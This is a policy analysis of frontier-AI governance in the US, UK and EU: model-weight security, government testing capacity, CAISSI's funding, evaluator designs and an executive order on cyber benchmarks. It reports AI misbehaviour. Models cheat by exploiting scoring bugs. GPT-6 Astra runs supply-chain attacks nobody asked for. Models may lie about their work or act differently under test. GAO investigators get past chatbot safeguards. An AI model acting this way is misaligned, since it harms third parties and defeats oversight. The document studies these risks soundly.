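The SAFE draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This rule seems to fit an escape like the attack on Hugging Face better than a theft, because a spy who attacks someone with a stolen model intends the attack.

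Most of the other proposals also focus on what a model might do rather than who might steal it. In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Anthropic's own draft would let a judge halt a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER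 Act. The draft would also override some state laws.

A narrow law to prevent the theft of model weights might pass more easily than any of these. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that Congress could order companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks some measures that both parties already like could get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. That number is a guess, and support may fade once companies explain how long such an order would halt their training. But protecting American technology from China would plausibly win over Republicans who dislike other AI rules.

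Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Supporters could instead attach a security requirement for AI companies to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto.

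Even if Congress acted quickly, its requirements would take a year or more to apply. If it passed the SAFE draft in January 2027, most of the measures would start in July 2028. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. A company that waited until then to plan a secure site, order suitable chips and vet its staff would have little chance of reaching SL5 by 2029, the later of the SL5 Task Force's target dates.

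## State capacity: what governments can see, judge and do

A law that lets the government block a dangerous model helps only if someone in government knows about the model, can tell that it is dangerous, and decides before the company releases it. The argument's third premise is that governments do not yet have the state capacity to do this reliably. For AI, state capacity means being able to obtain information, understand it, and act on it in time, and having the authority to do so.

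A government that lacks one of these abilities gets little use out of the others. Suppose a company discovers that its next model can break into banks, and plans to release it in six weeks. The news takes two weeks to reach an official who sees why it matters. Testing the claim takes four more weeks and agreeing on an order takes another three, so the order comes three weeks after the release. The government already had the legal power it needed, so a stronger law would not have helped. With enough testers to finish in one week, it could have issued the order just in time.

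State capacity is different from regulation, because a state can have rules it cannot apply. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for another year. Capacity also depends on more than headcount, since a small staff that can test models itself may be more useful to a minister than a much larger one that has to ask the company. The US federal government employs around two million civilians, yet IFP found that even public knowledge about frontier AI circulates mainly among specialists and seldom reaches the agencies. Policymakers get few briefings, and those tend to be "high-level and sanitized".

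The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* offers a useful comparison with American car safety. Government researchers run cars into walls with dummies inside, analyse the results, publish them and set national standards. But they can buy a car from a dealer, whereas an unreleased AI model exists only at the company that developed it.

### Three governments compared

No government publishes a score for these abilities, so the entries below are rough judgements.

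| Ability | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Mostly voluntary cooperation by companies, plus strong intelligence agencies | Voluntary access to models | Legal right to demand documents and access to a model |
| Understanding it | Small testing centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director | Testing institute with about eight times that budget | AI Office with more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on frontier models |
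| Authority to act | Export controls and other general laws, but no law written for dangerous models | No statutory powers for the institute | Can require changes or withdrawal, and can fine companies |
| Acting in time | Quick when the White House wants something, but poorly prepared | Can warn quickly but cannot order anything | Enforcement began only in August 2026 |

UK AISI's strength is its expertise. It has a budget of roughly $80 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Companies presumably let it test their models because they get skilled work for free and want good relations with a government. But a company with something to hide could refuse, and AISI could complain but not overrule the refusal. Even a British law requiring access would have limited reach, because most frontier companies are American and the British government could do little more than keep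 their models off the British market.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, so it can do more than its own staff could alone. It is less clear that the Commission can act quickly. The AI Act lets it open a "structured dialogue" with a company before making a formal demand, which suits a dispute about paperwork better than a model that is already causing damage. The British government probably understands frontier models better than the Commission does, but it cannot order a company to withdraw one.

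IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. But testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so the eightfold difference in actual spending is a fairer measure of the gap, and it is still large.

### How much Washington knows

American agencies depend on AI companies for much of their information. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to the company's account in Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic could see the hackers' requests because they went through its service, while an agency under attack would have seen only the attack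 on itself.

The government also struggled when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived. Both models were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks by themselves. Within days, according to IFP, the White House had set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. But weeks after Mythos was released, CISA, the agency responsible for defending infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, still had no access to the model. IFP treats the episode as proof that the government was unprepared after more than a year of warnings. But officials did react within days, so they lacked preparation and access more than speed.

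Some agencies know more. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption (Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). A joint statement with other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Somebody at the agency must have learned of the discoveries and been able to judge them. The premise is therefore too strong as a claim that nobody in Washington understands frontier AI, but more plausible as a claim about civilian agencies and about whether agencies share what they know.

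Outsiders know still less about how well the companies protect themselves. Anthropic said that RAND made the December assessments of its security without access to its systems. If that is right, the reported finding about SL3 deserves less weight than one based on an inspection, although Anthropic's own admission in August supports it. No federal law gives the government a routine right to make such an inspection.

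Congress is trying to get better information through personal contacts. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus that will ask contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services what went wrong when an AI system fails, according to Lau and colleagues. That may work well enough for a single incident, but it depends on which contacts respond.

### The condition of CAISSI

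The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the American body meant to understand frontier models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration shifted its focus towards national security and foreign competition in June 2025, and it took its current name in the autumn of 2026.

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the standards institute that the centre belongs to, has also served as its acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

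CAISI may still be testing models and telling officials what it finds. But state governments, other companies and most of Congress cannot use results they never see, and outside researchers cannot check whether the tests were any good. Without published results, it is also hard to judge how much damage the changes of director have done.

The centre's purpose has also become less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role remains for government testing if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit those evaluators' access or drop them. Another is that a government team can use classified intelligence and work with the Energy Department on nuclear risks, which a private firm could hardly do alone.

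*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the existing centre lacks the resources and powers to evaluate, monitor or respond to the most advanced threats alone. Congress could give the centre more money without giving it those powers. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would make the centre permanent and require it to have a director within three months. The centre would also receive auditors' reports on frontier companies. But for much of its other information it would rely on what is public or what companies volunteer, and the standards it developed would be voluntary.

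### Closer to the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The agency cited two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Critics fear that the arrangement will politicise the centre's findings. Suppose its staff discover that a model from a company close to the president would help someone build a biological weapon. If they report to the president's advisers, they may have to tone the result down or keep it quiet, whereas at a scientific institute they could publish it, or at least resist pressure to change it. Outsiders would also be less likely to trust an honest finding that a model is safe if the president's advisers might have edited it.

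Others think, with some reason, that staff closer to the president would have more influence, and perhaps more money. A finding that reaches the president the same afternoon can lead to action before a model is released, whereas one that has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department may arrive too late. In June the administration also showed that it can act quickly and forcefully, when its export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models.

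The centre could gain speed and lose credibility at the same time, though neither effect is easy to demonstrate so far. It had stopped publishing by August, and the request to report to the White House was still recent in November, so the new arrangement probably did not cause the stoppage. Money for the centre in the president's budget request for 2028 would be an early sign of more influence. If staff were found to have tried to publish and been unable to, that would suggest political interference early on, but outsiders might never hear of it.

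The Super Intelligence Force complicates the centre's position. Clayton heads the force, which also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees these appointments as a sign that the administration wants to treat model safety as a national security matter. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

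The force can add authority and speed, because its leaders can give orders to agencies and press companies to act. It adds less understanding, since somebody still has to test the models and read the auditors' reports. If the companies hire auditors as the force has told them to, the government will receive more documents, and a centre the size of CAISSI would have trouble reading them critically. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies keep the promises they made in September.

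### What better testing would cost

The 2026 spending agreement sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal appropriations. The wording sets no minimum for the centre. IFP puts the centre's actual budget at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a government technology fund spread over two years.

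IFP then estimated what the centre would need. A limited version that runs basic tests and writes basic standards would cost $26 million a year. For $84 million, the centre could do every task given to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, such as testing foreign models for hidden back doors and working with the intelligence agencies. IFP reached these figures by listing tasks, estimating how many people each would take and comparing the result with bodies like UK AISI. It also consulted AI evaluation organisations, which may have raised the estimates, because people who do this work tend to think it needs more staff.

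The estimate assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025. It adds 10 per cent for overheads, then another 18 per cent for contractors and computing. These assumptions give a rough figure for how many people each sum would pay for.

| Source of the figure | Amount per year | Staff it would pay for |
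|---|---|---|
| Spending agreement for 2026 | Up to $10 million | 22 |
| House committee's bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | 44 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's fully equipped centre | $84 million | 185 |
| House bill as Vedomosti describes it, 2027 to 2029 | $100 million | 220 |

These figures show that the current appropriation pays for a team of a few dozen people at most. The actual headcount may differ, because CAISSI may pay less, borrow staff from other agencies or spend more on computing. IFP also warns that senior researchers will expect more than the top of the normal pay scale, and NIST can pay that only through special arrangements.

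Hardly anyone in authority objects to giving the centre more money. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to make the centre permanent with $20 million a year. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that he fully supported raising the sum. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), proposed by Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, would have raised it to $100 million.

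Obernolte then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he said it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. It may have mattered as much as the first, since a centre with $100 million and a low cap would have to spend much of the money on contractors.

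The larger sum has since been reported again. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, reports that House Republicans want to pass a summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and that the bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Roll Call's account of the June bill puts the funding at $20 million a year for six years. Vedomosti may be describing a later text or a figure still under negotiation.

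Even if the bill passed, it would only authorise Congress to provide up to that amount. A separate appropriation would have to supply the money, in this case the Senate's 2027 bill for the Commerce and Justice Departments. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and does not mention CAISSI. The centre could still get a share, because its 2026 money appeared only in the statement that explained the spending agreement. But Federal Budget IQ put NIST's total for 2026 at $1.85 billion. If the two totals cover the same things, the centre would be asking for several times its current budget while its parent agency's budget was shrinking. The bill's text, dated 12 November, was a draft for the committee's use (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), so the sums can still change.

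The administration could fund the centre without waiting for Congress. IFP says about 70 per cent of NIST's main research account, roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible, so a fully equipped centre would take about 11 per cent of the flexible part, and other NIST work would lose that money. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation that would let companies and charities help NIST, for example with fellowships. That would bring in talent, but CAISSI would have to be careful about accepting help from the companies whose models it tests.

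Money alone would do little for the first ability, obtaining information. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring audits and incident reports (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with Obernolte, has since been working on a version that would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

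### Can a government that gets hacked protect others?

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using an AI tool to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denies it. The suspected breach complicates the argument that the government should help guard AI companies, because the government may have failed to protect its own networks.

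The damage may be smaller than the list of victims suggests. Earlier reports of a CIA breach concerned an unclassified system for analysing public information, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, and an official said the hackers had obtained nothing classified. The Times linked the tool, called Artex, to suspected intrusions at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Investigators did not yet know whether the hackers had taken anything particularly sensitive.

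The evidence against China is also incomplete. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* recounts that a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer to help organisations defend themselves, and that hackers then used it for attacks. Anyone can download Artex, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet, so its use in an attack is weak evidence of who the attacker is. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used Artex against hundreds of organisations, but that does not show that the same group broke into the agencies.

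The government did reasonably well at seeing and understanding Artex. The FBI published a warning about it on 13 November, and CISA followed with an alert in the week of the Times report. Acting in time was harder, because intruders using Artex sometimes gained privileged access within three hours. The tool largely tries known flaws that the victim has not patched, so an agency that takes weeks to install a patch can understand the danger and still get hacked. It is unclear whether the breaches happened before or after the FBI's warning.

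CISA, which helps civilian agencies protect their networks, lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025, as Newsmax reported that November. It has not had a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. After the breaches, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called on the administration to rebuild the agency. The job cuts almost certainly did not help, but the breaches do not prove that the cuts were to blame. Chinese intelligence services have been trying to get into American government networks for 15 years, including when CISA had more staff.

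A government that fails to secure its own networks can still help companies defend theirs, though companies would be unwise to trust it with their secrets. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that no company can learn, and a breach at the Agriculture Department does not make that knowledge worse. The agencies can also test a company's systems by attacking them, as Sella Nevo proposes.

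The case is more worrying for plans that have companies give the government valuable material to protect, such as model weights, staff vetting files or reports that list their weak points. Aschenbrenner thought that only a government could fully protect frontier AI, but the breaches are a reason to doubt that it would do so automatically. They are weaker evidence against a purpose-built site without an internet connection, since a tool like Artex could not reach it from outside. But officials would also write reports about that site, and a thief who found them on an ordinary office network would learn where to start an attack.

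## Evaluation bodies: access, independence and powers

A government that cannot test frontier models itself has to rely on others' findings, most of which now come from the companies. Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Brundage runs an institute that promotes independent audits, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for outside evaluators.

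An evaluation body is a public or private organisation that tests models or inspects a developer's safeguards. How useful its findings are depends mainly on what it is allowed to see, who pays it, who can overrule it and what must happen after a bad result. For example, an evaluator might discover that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it. If the evaluator could only chat with the finished model, it may be unable to explain why this happens. If the company pays the evaluator and can replace it next year, the evaluator has a reason to understate the finding. If the company can veto publication, it can keep the finding secret. And if no rule requires action after a bad result, the company can release the model anyway.

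### Testing, auditing and setting the standard

A tester runs a model and records what it does, such as giving useful help with a dangerous virus in three of ten attempts. An auditor inspects the company, and might check whether the filter meant to block those answers covers every way customers can reach the model. Someone must also set the standard by deciding whether three in ten is too many and what the company must do about it.

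Testing has become harder now that models act as agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Older tests checked whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass such a test despite making a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would see only by reading every step.

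An audit is only as demanding as the standard it checks against. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some auditors may therefore start work before there is a standard to apply. The companies also write these standards themselves, so a company can set an easy standard and pass its audit without misleading the auditor.

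*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, proposes that the government write the standard. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The paper bases the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

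Sorting AI models by how dangerous they are is harder than the nuclear comparison suggests. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is, and two competent testers may put the same model at different levels. Six months may be enough to develop a first scale, but probably not one that a court could rely on.

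### Six designs

The main designs that governments and companies have tried or proposed differ widely in what the evaluator can see and what happens after a bad result.

| Design | What it may see | Who pays or selects the evaluator | Who has the last word | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government testing (CAISSI, UK AISI) | Models that companies agree to share, sometimes before release | Taxpayers pay | The company decides on access and release | The company may repair the fault |
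| Executive Order 14409 | Models that developers volunteer, for up to 30 days | Taxpayers pay | The NSA's director on whether a model is covered, the developer on release | Early access for the government and chosen partners |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Unreleased models, code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires | OpenAI selects them | OpenAI | Published findings, which OpenAI may act on |
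| Yearly audits (Illinois SB 315) | Evidence about a company's safeguards | Normally the audited company | The state, on whether an audit must take place | A record that the state can use |
| Licensed private assessors (California SB 813) | Whatever the assessor requires for its approval | The developer selects from licensed bodies | The state, which licenses the assessors | The developer loses or fails to get approval |
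| Hazard scale with resident examiners (November 2026 paper) | The company's work while it makes key decisions | Independent examiners, as in banking and nuclear power | The government, which defines the hazard | Stronger safeguards, and penalties for hiding known risks |

Only the last three would give a company a legal reason to accept examination, but voluntary testing can still find real faults. In July 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The holes at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more work, the team combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and succeeded in about half its attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

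OpenAI could fix these holes before criminals found them, but a company may be less willing to cooperate when a finding threatens a product launch. NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major models before and after release. But they neither required anyone to publish the results nor covered every frontier company, as Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

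An evaluator can take money from the companies it tests and still be independent. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the industry it regulates, but a power plant cannot choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report. The risk to independence is greater when the company also chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by firms they choose. That is close to true for most published claims, though it leaves out the government's own tests.

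### The classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gives the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

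A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These might be, for example, a bank and an electricity company that would use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may have to wait longer. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, and a developer may release a model whatever its score on the benchmark.

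The arrangement could still give defenders a head start, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing is meant to. But the Congressional Research Service identifies three ways a dangerous model could go undetected: its developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers, a risk made more credible by the suspected breaches of several agencies in December.

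By September the White House had finished the framework but not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but objects that without published thresholds and deadlines, the review depends on officials' discretion. She suggests copying the export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret. An AI company could then know in advance that its model needs a review without seeing the test.

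Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. Its columnist doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, and thinks the real purpose is to give the government a head start on capabilities it may want to keep private. Secret questions also have a scientific advantage, since a developer cannot train its model to answer them. These are good reasons to hide the test, but they do not explain why the threshold, the timetable and the rules for choosing partners must also be secret.

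### One official, two jobs

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the more specific objection that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the NSA's benchmark misses an important kind of attack, the same people who overlooked it will use the benchmark to conclude that a model is below the threshold, and no outsider has the access to notice the mistake.

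The objection is largely right. Under the order, three departments develop the benchmark together, but the director makes the determination and must consult other officials first, all of them in government. The power is limited, though, because the government only asks to examine a covered model, and the label does not stop anyone from releasing it. Leaving a dangerous model uncovered would be the more serious mistake, because the government might then not examine it at all.

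Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres work under long-term government contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would address part of De Mooy's complaint.

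The research centres would be much more independent of the companies than of the NSA. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors, and the NSA sponsors one of the centres Liu names, the computing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a centre could catch technical errors, the main benefit Liu claims, but it would be less likely to resist the NSA in a political dispute. An assessor that answered to Congress would be better placed to resist, but it would need new clearances and secure rooms.

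Liu concedes that an extra assessor takes time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. She does not estimate how long it would be. If the assessor needed ten days with each model and the NSA waited for it to finish, the NSA would have 20 of its 30 days left. They could lose less time by working in parallel, and the assessor could review the benchmark itself before any model arrived. The delay looks manageable if the assessor checks the benchmark thoroughly once and only spot-checks individual models.

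### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with continuing access to its systems. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company should have embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. The White House accord contains a similar promise that would let outside experts raise the alarm if they saw something going wrong. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) traces the idea to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency chooses its own inspectors, although a country may reject individuals.

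OpenAI has chosen four organisations for the first stage, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

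The evaluators can see evidence that a tester with only the finished model cannot. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, may show that it once lied about its work and later seemed to stop. The evaluators can then look for signs of whether it stopped lying or only learned to lie more convincingly. OpenAI's monitoring records can also show how often the company had to step in, which its public account might leave out.

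OpenAI still decides whether to use a model internally or release it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviews may be rigorous, and OpenAI has held back models, but outside evaluators have no vote on the decisions.

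None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, covers protection against theft. All four organisations could finish their work and publish favourable reports while a foreign state was copying the company's weights. Politicians who hear that outsiders now inspect OpenAI may assume that they inspect its defences too. The evaluators also add to the number of insiders, and if each receives code or checkpoints on its own computers, a thief could steal them from four more places. The evaluators should therefore work on the company's systems and under its security rules.

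The November policy paper also compares the examiners it wants in AI companies to the staff the Pentagon stations in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Because the Pentagon is the customer, its staff can refuse a faulty weapon. An AI examiner needs a comparable power, or at least a regulator who will use one. Bank examiners found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but they did not get the bank to fix them in time. Their good access and independence helped little because nobody acted forcefully on the findings.

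Examiners who spend years in one company may also start to see things as its staff do. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector stays at one plant. AI companies could rotate evaluators too, but the field is small, and evaluators may well go on to work for the company they examine.

### Audits required by law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires yearly audits of frontier developers, which California's SB 53 does not. A company that dislikes its auditor's report may look for a more lenient auditor the next year, but it must still be audited.

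A company may release several AI models between yearly audits, and someone has to test what each important release can do. An audit of security procedures stays useful for longer than a test of one model. If an auditor finds that too many employees can copy the weights, that finding is still useful when the next model arrives. Yearly audits therefore seem better suited to security than to measuring models' capabilities.

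California's SB 813 would let the state license private organisations to assess AI developers, and an early version offered approved developers some protection in lawsuits. The revised FRONTIER Act in Congress also relies on licensed private assessors. Using private assessors reduces the need for government experts, who are scarce, and competition for customers may lead assessors to find quicker and cheaper ways to test. But assessors may also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities turned out to be much riskier than their ratings indicated. A state could reduce this danger by assigning assessors to companies or repeating some of the assessors' tests.

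AB 1405, another California bill, would create a public register of AI auditors. A register helps people identify auditors and know whom to complain about, but it does not show that the auditors are any good. California's choices could matter well beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues about the implementation of SB 53.

### Three horizons for one model

Three evaluations from 2026 show what testers can and cannot establish. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June it published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

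A tester can get different results from the same runs partly because models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Suppose a model tries 20 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves eight properly, cheats on six and fails six.

- If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds on 40 per cent, and its horizon is under eight hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70 per cent, and its horizon is over eight hours.
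- If the tester leaves out the runs with cheating, it succeeds on 8 of 14, or 57 per cent, and its horizon is a little over eight hours.

Each method is reasonable for some purpose. An employer wants to know how often a model does the work properly, so cheating counts as failure. Someone worried about what a model could do if it tried may object that the model might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The disagreement becomes a problem when a law or company policy sets a threshold such as eight hours, because the choice of method then determines whether the rule applies. METR was right to publish the differing results instead of picking one number, but a regulator would have needed to choose the method in advance.

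### Astra's unrequested attacks

UK AISI ran simulated tests on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or a supplier that the victim trusts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such unrequested attacks in 6.3 per cent of runs.

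This is good evidence that Astra was more inclined than Sol to go beyond its instructions in this setting. It does not mean that 29.2 per cent of customers' tasks would lead to an attack, since most customers do not use a model for hacking and the released version has the filters that AISI had OpenAI leave off. The model may also have suspected that it was in a simulation, which could have made it more reckless or more careful.

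Testing without the filters was still sensible, because it shows how much depends on them and because a thief who stole the weights would run the model without them. AISI could run this test only because OpenAI gave it a special version of the model. The results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing the model, though AISI may well have told OpenAI earlier.

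### A covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without asking the developers for access or telling them about the tests. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they chose the four using surveys and web traffic, and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to a scenario about damage to the electrical grid. The report published on 18 November omits the prompts and does not identify which chatbot produced which result.

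All four chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators still got usable information from each within 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to draw up attack plans, which they judged "largely viable" after research, site visits and expert advice. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports errors, including inaccurate maps and overlooked barriers, and nobody tested whether an attack would succeed.

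The test clearly shows that a determined user could get past the safeguards of all four products, but it is less informative about how much the chatbots helped. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic objected that the GAO had not measured this "uplift" because it had not compared its investigators with people who had only ordinary sources. The GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but considered it outside its task. It also agreed that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the products.

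CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the investigators said the details were "not novel" and often available online, but that AI had cut planning from what could have been weeks or months to hours. Their estimate may be right, and a saving of weeks would matter, but there was no comparison group to check it against. A better test would give similar people the same assignment, let half of them use a chatbot, and have experts mark the plans without knowing who had used one.

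In its reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its policies, a compliance rate of about 99 per cent. The investigators could still be right that the safeguards failed, because an average success rate is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who needs only a few useful answers and can keep asking.

### Why a good result proves little and a bad one is easy to dismiss

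A good test result covers only what the tester tried. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 per cent of such cases. That could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. Real tasks also differ from tests, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and a criminal can spend longer looking for a weakness than a tester with a two-week deadline.

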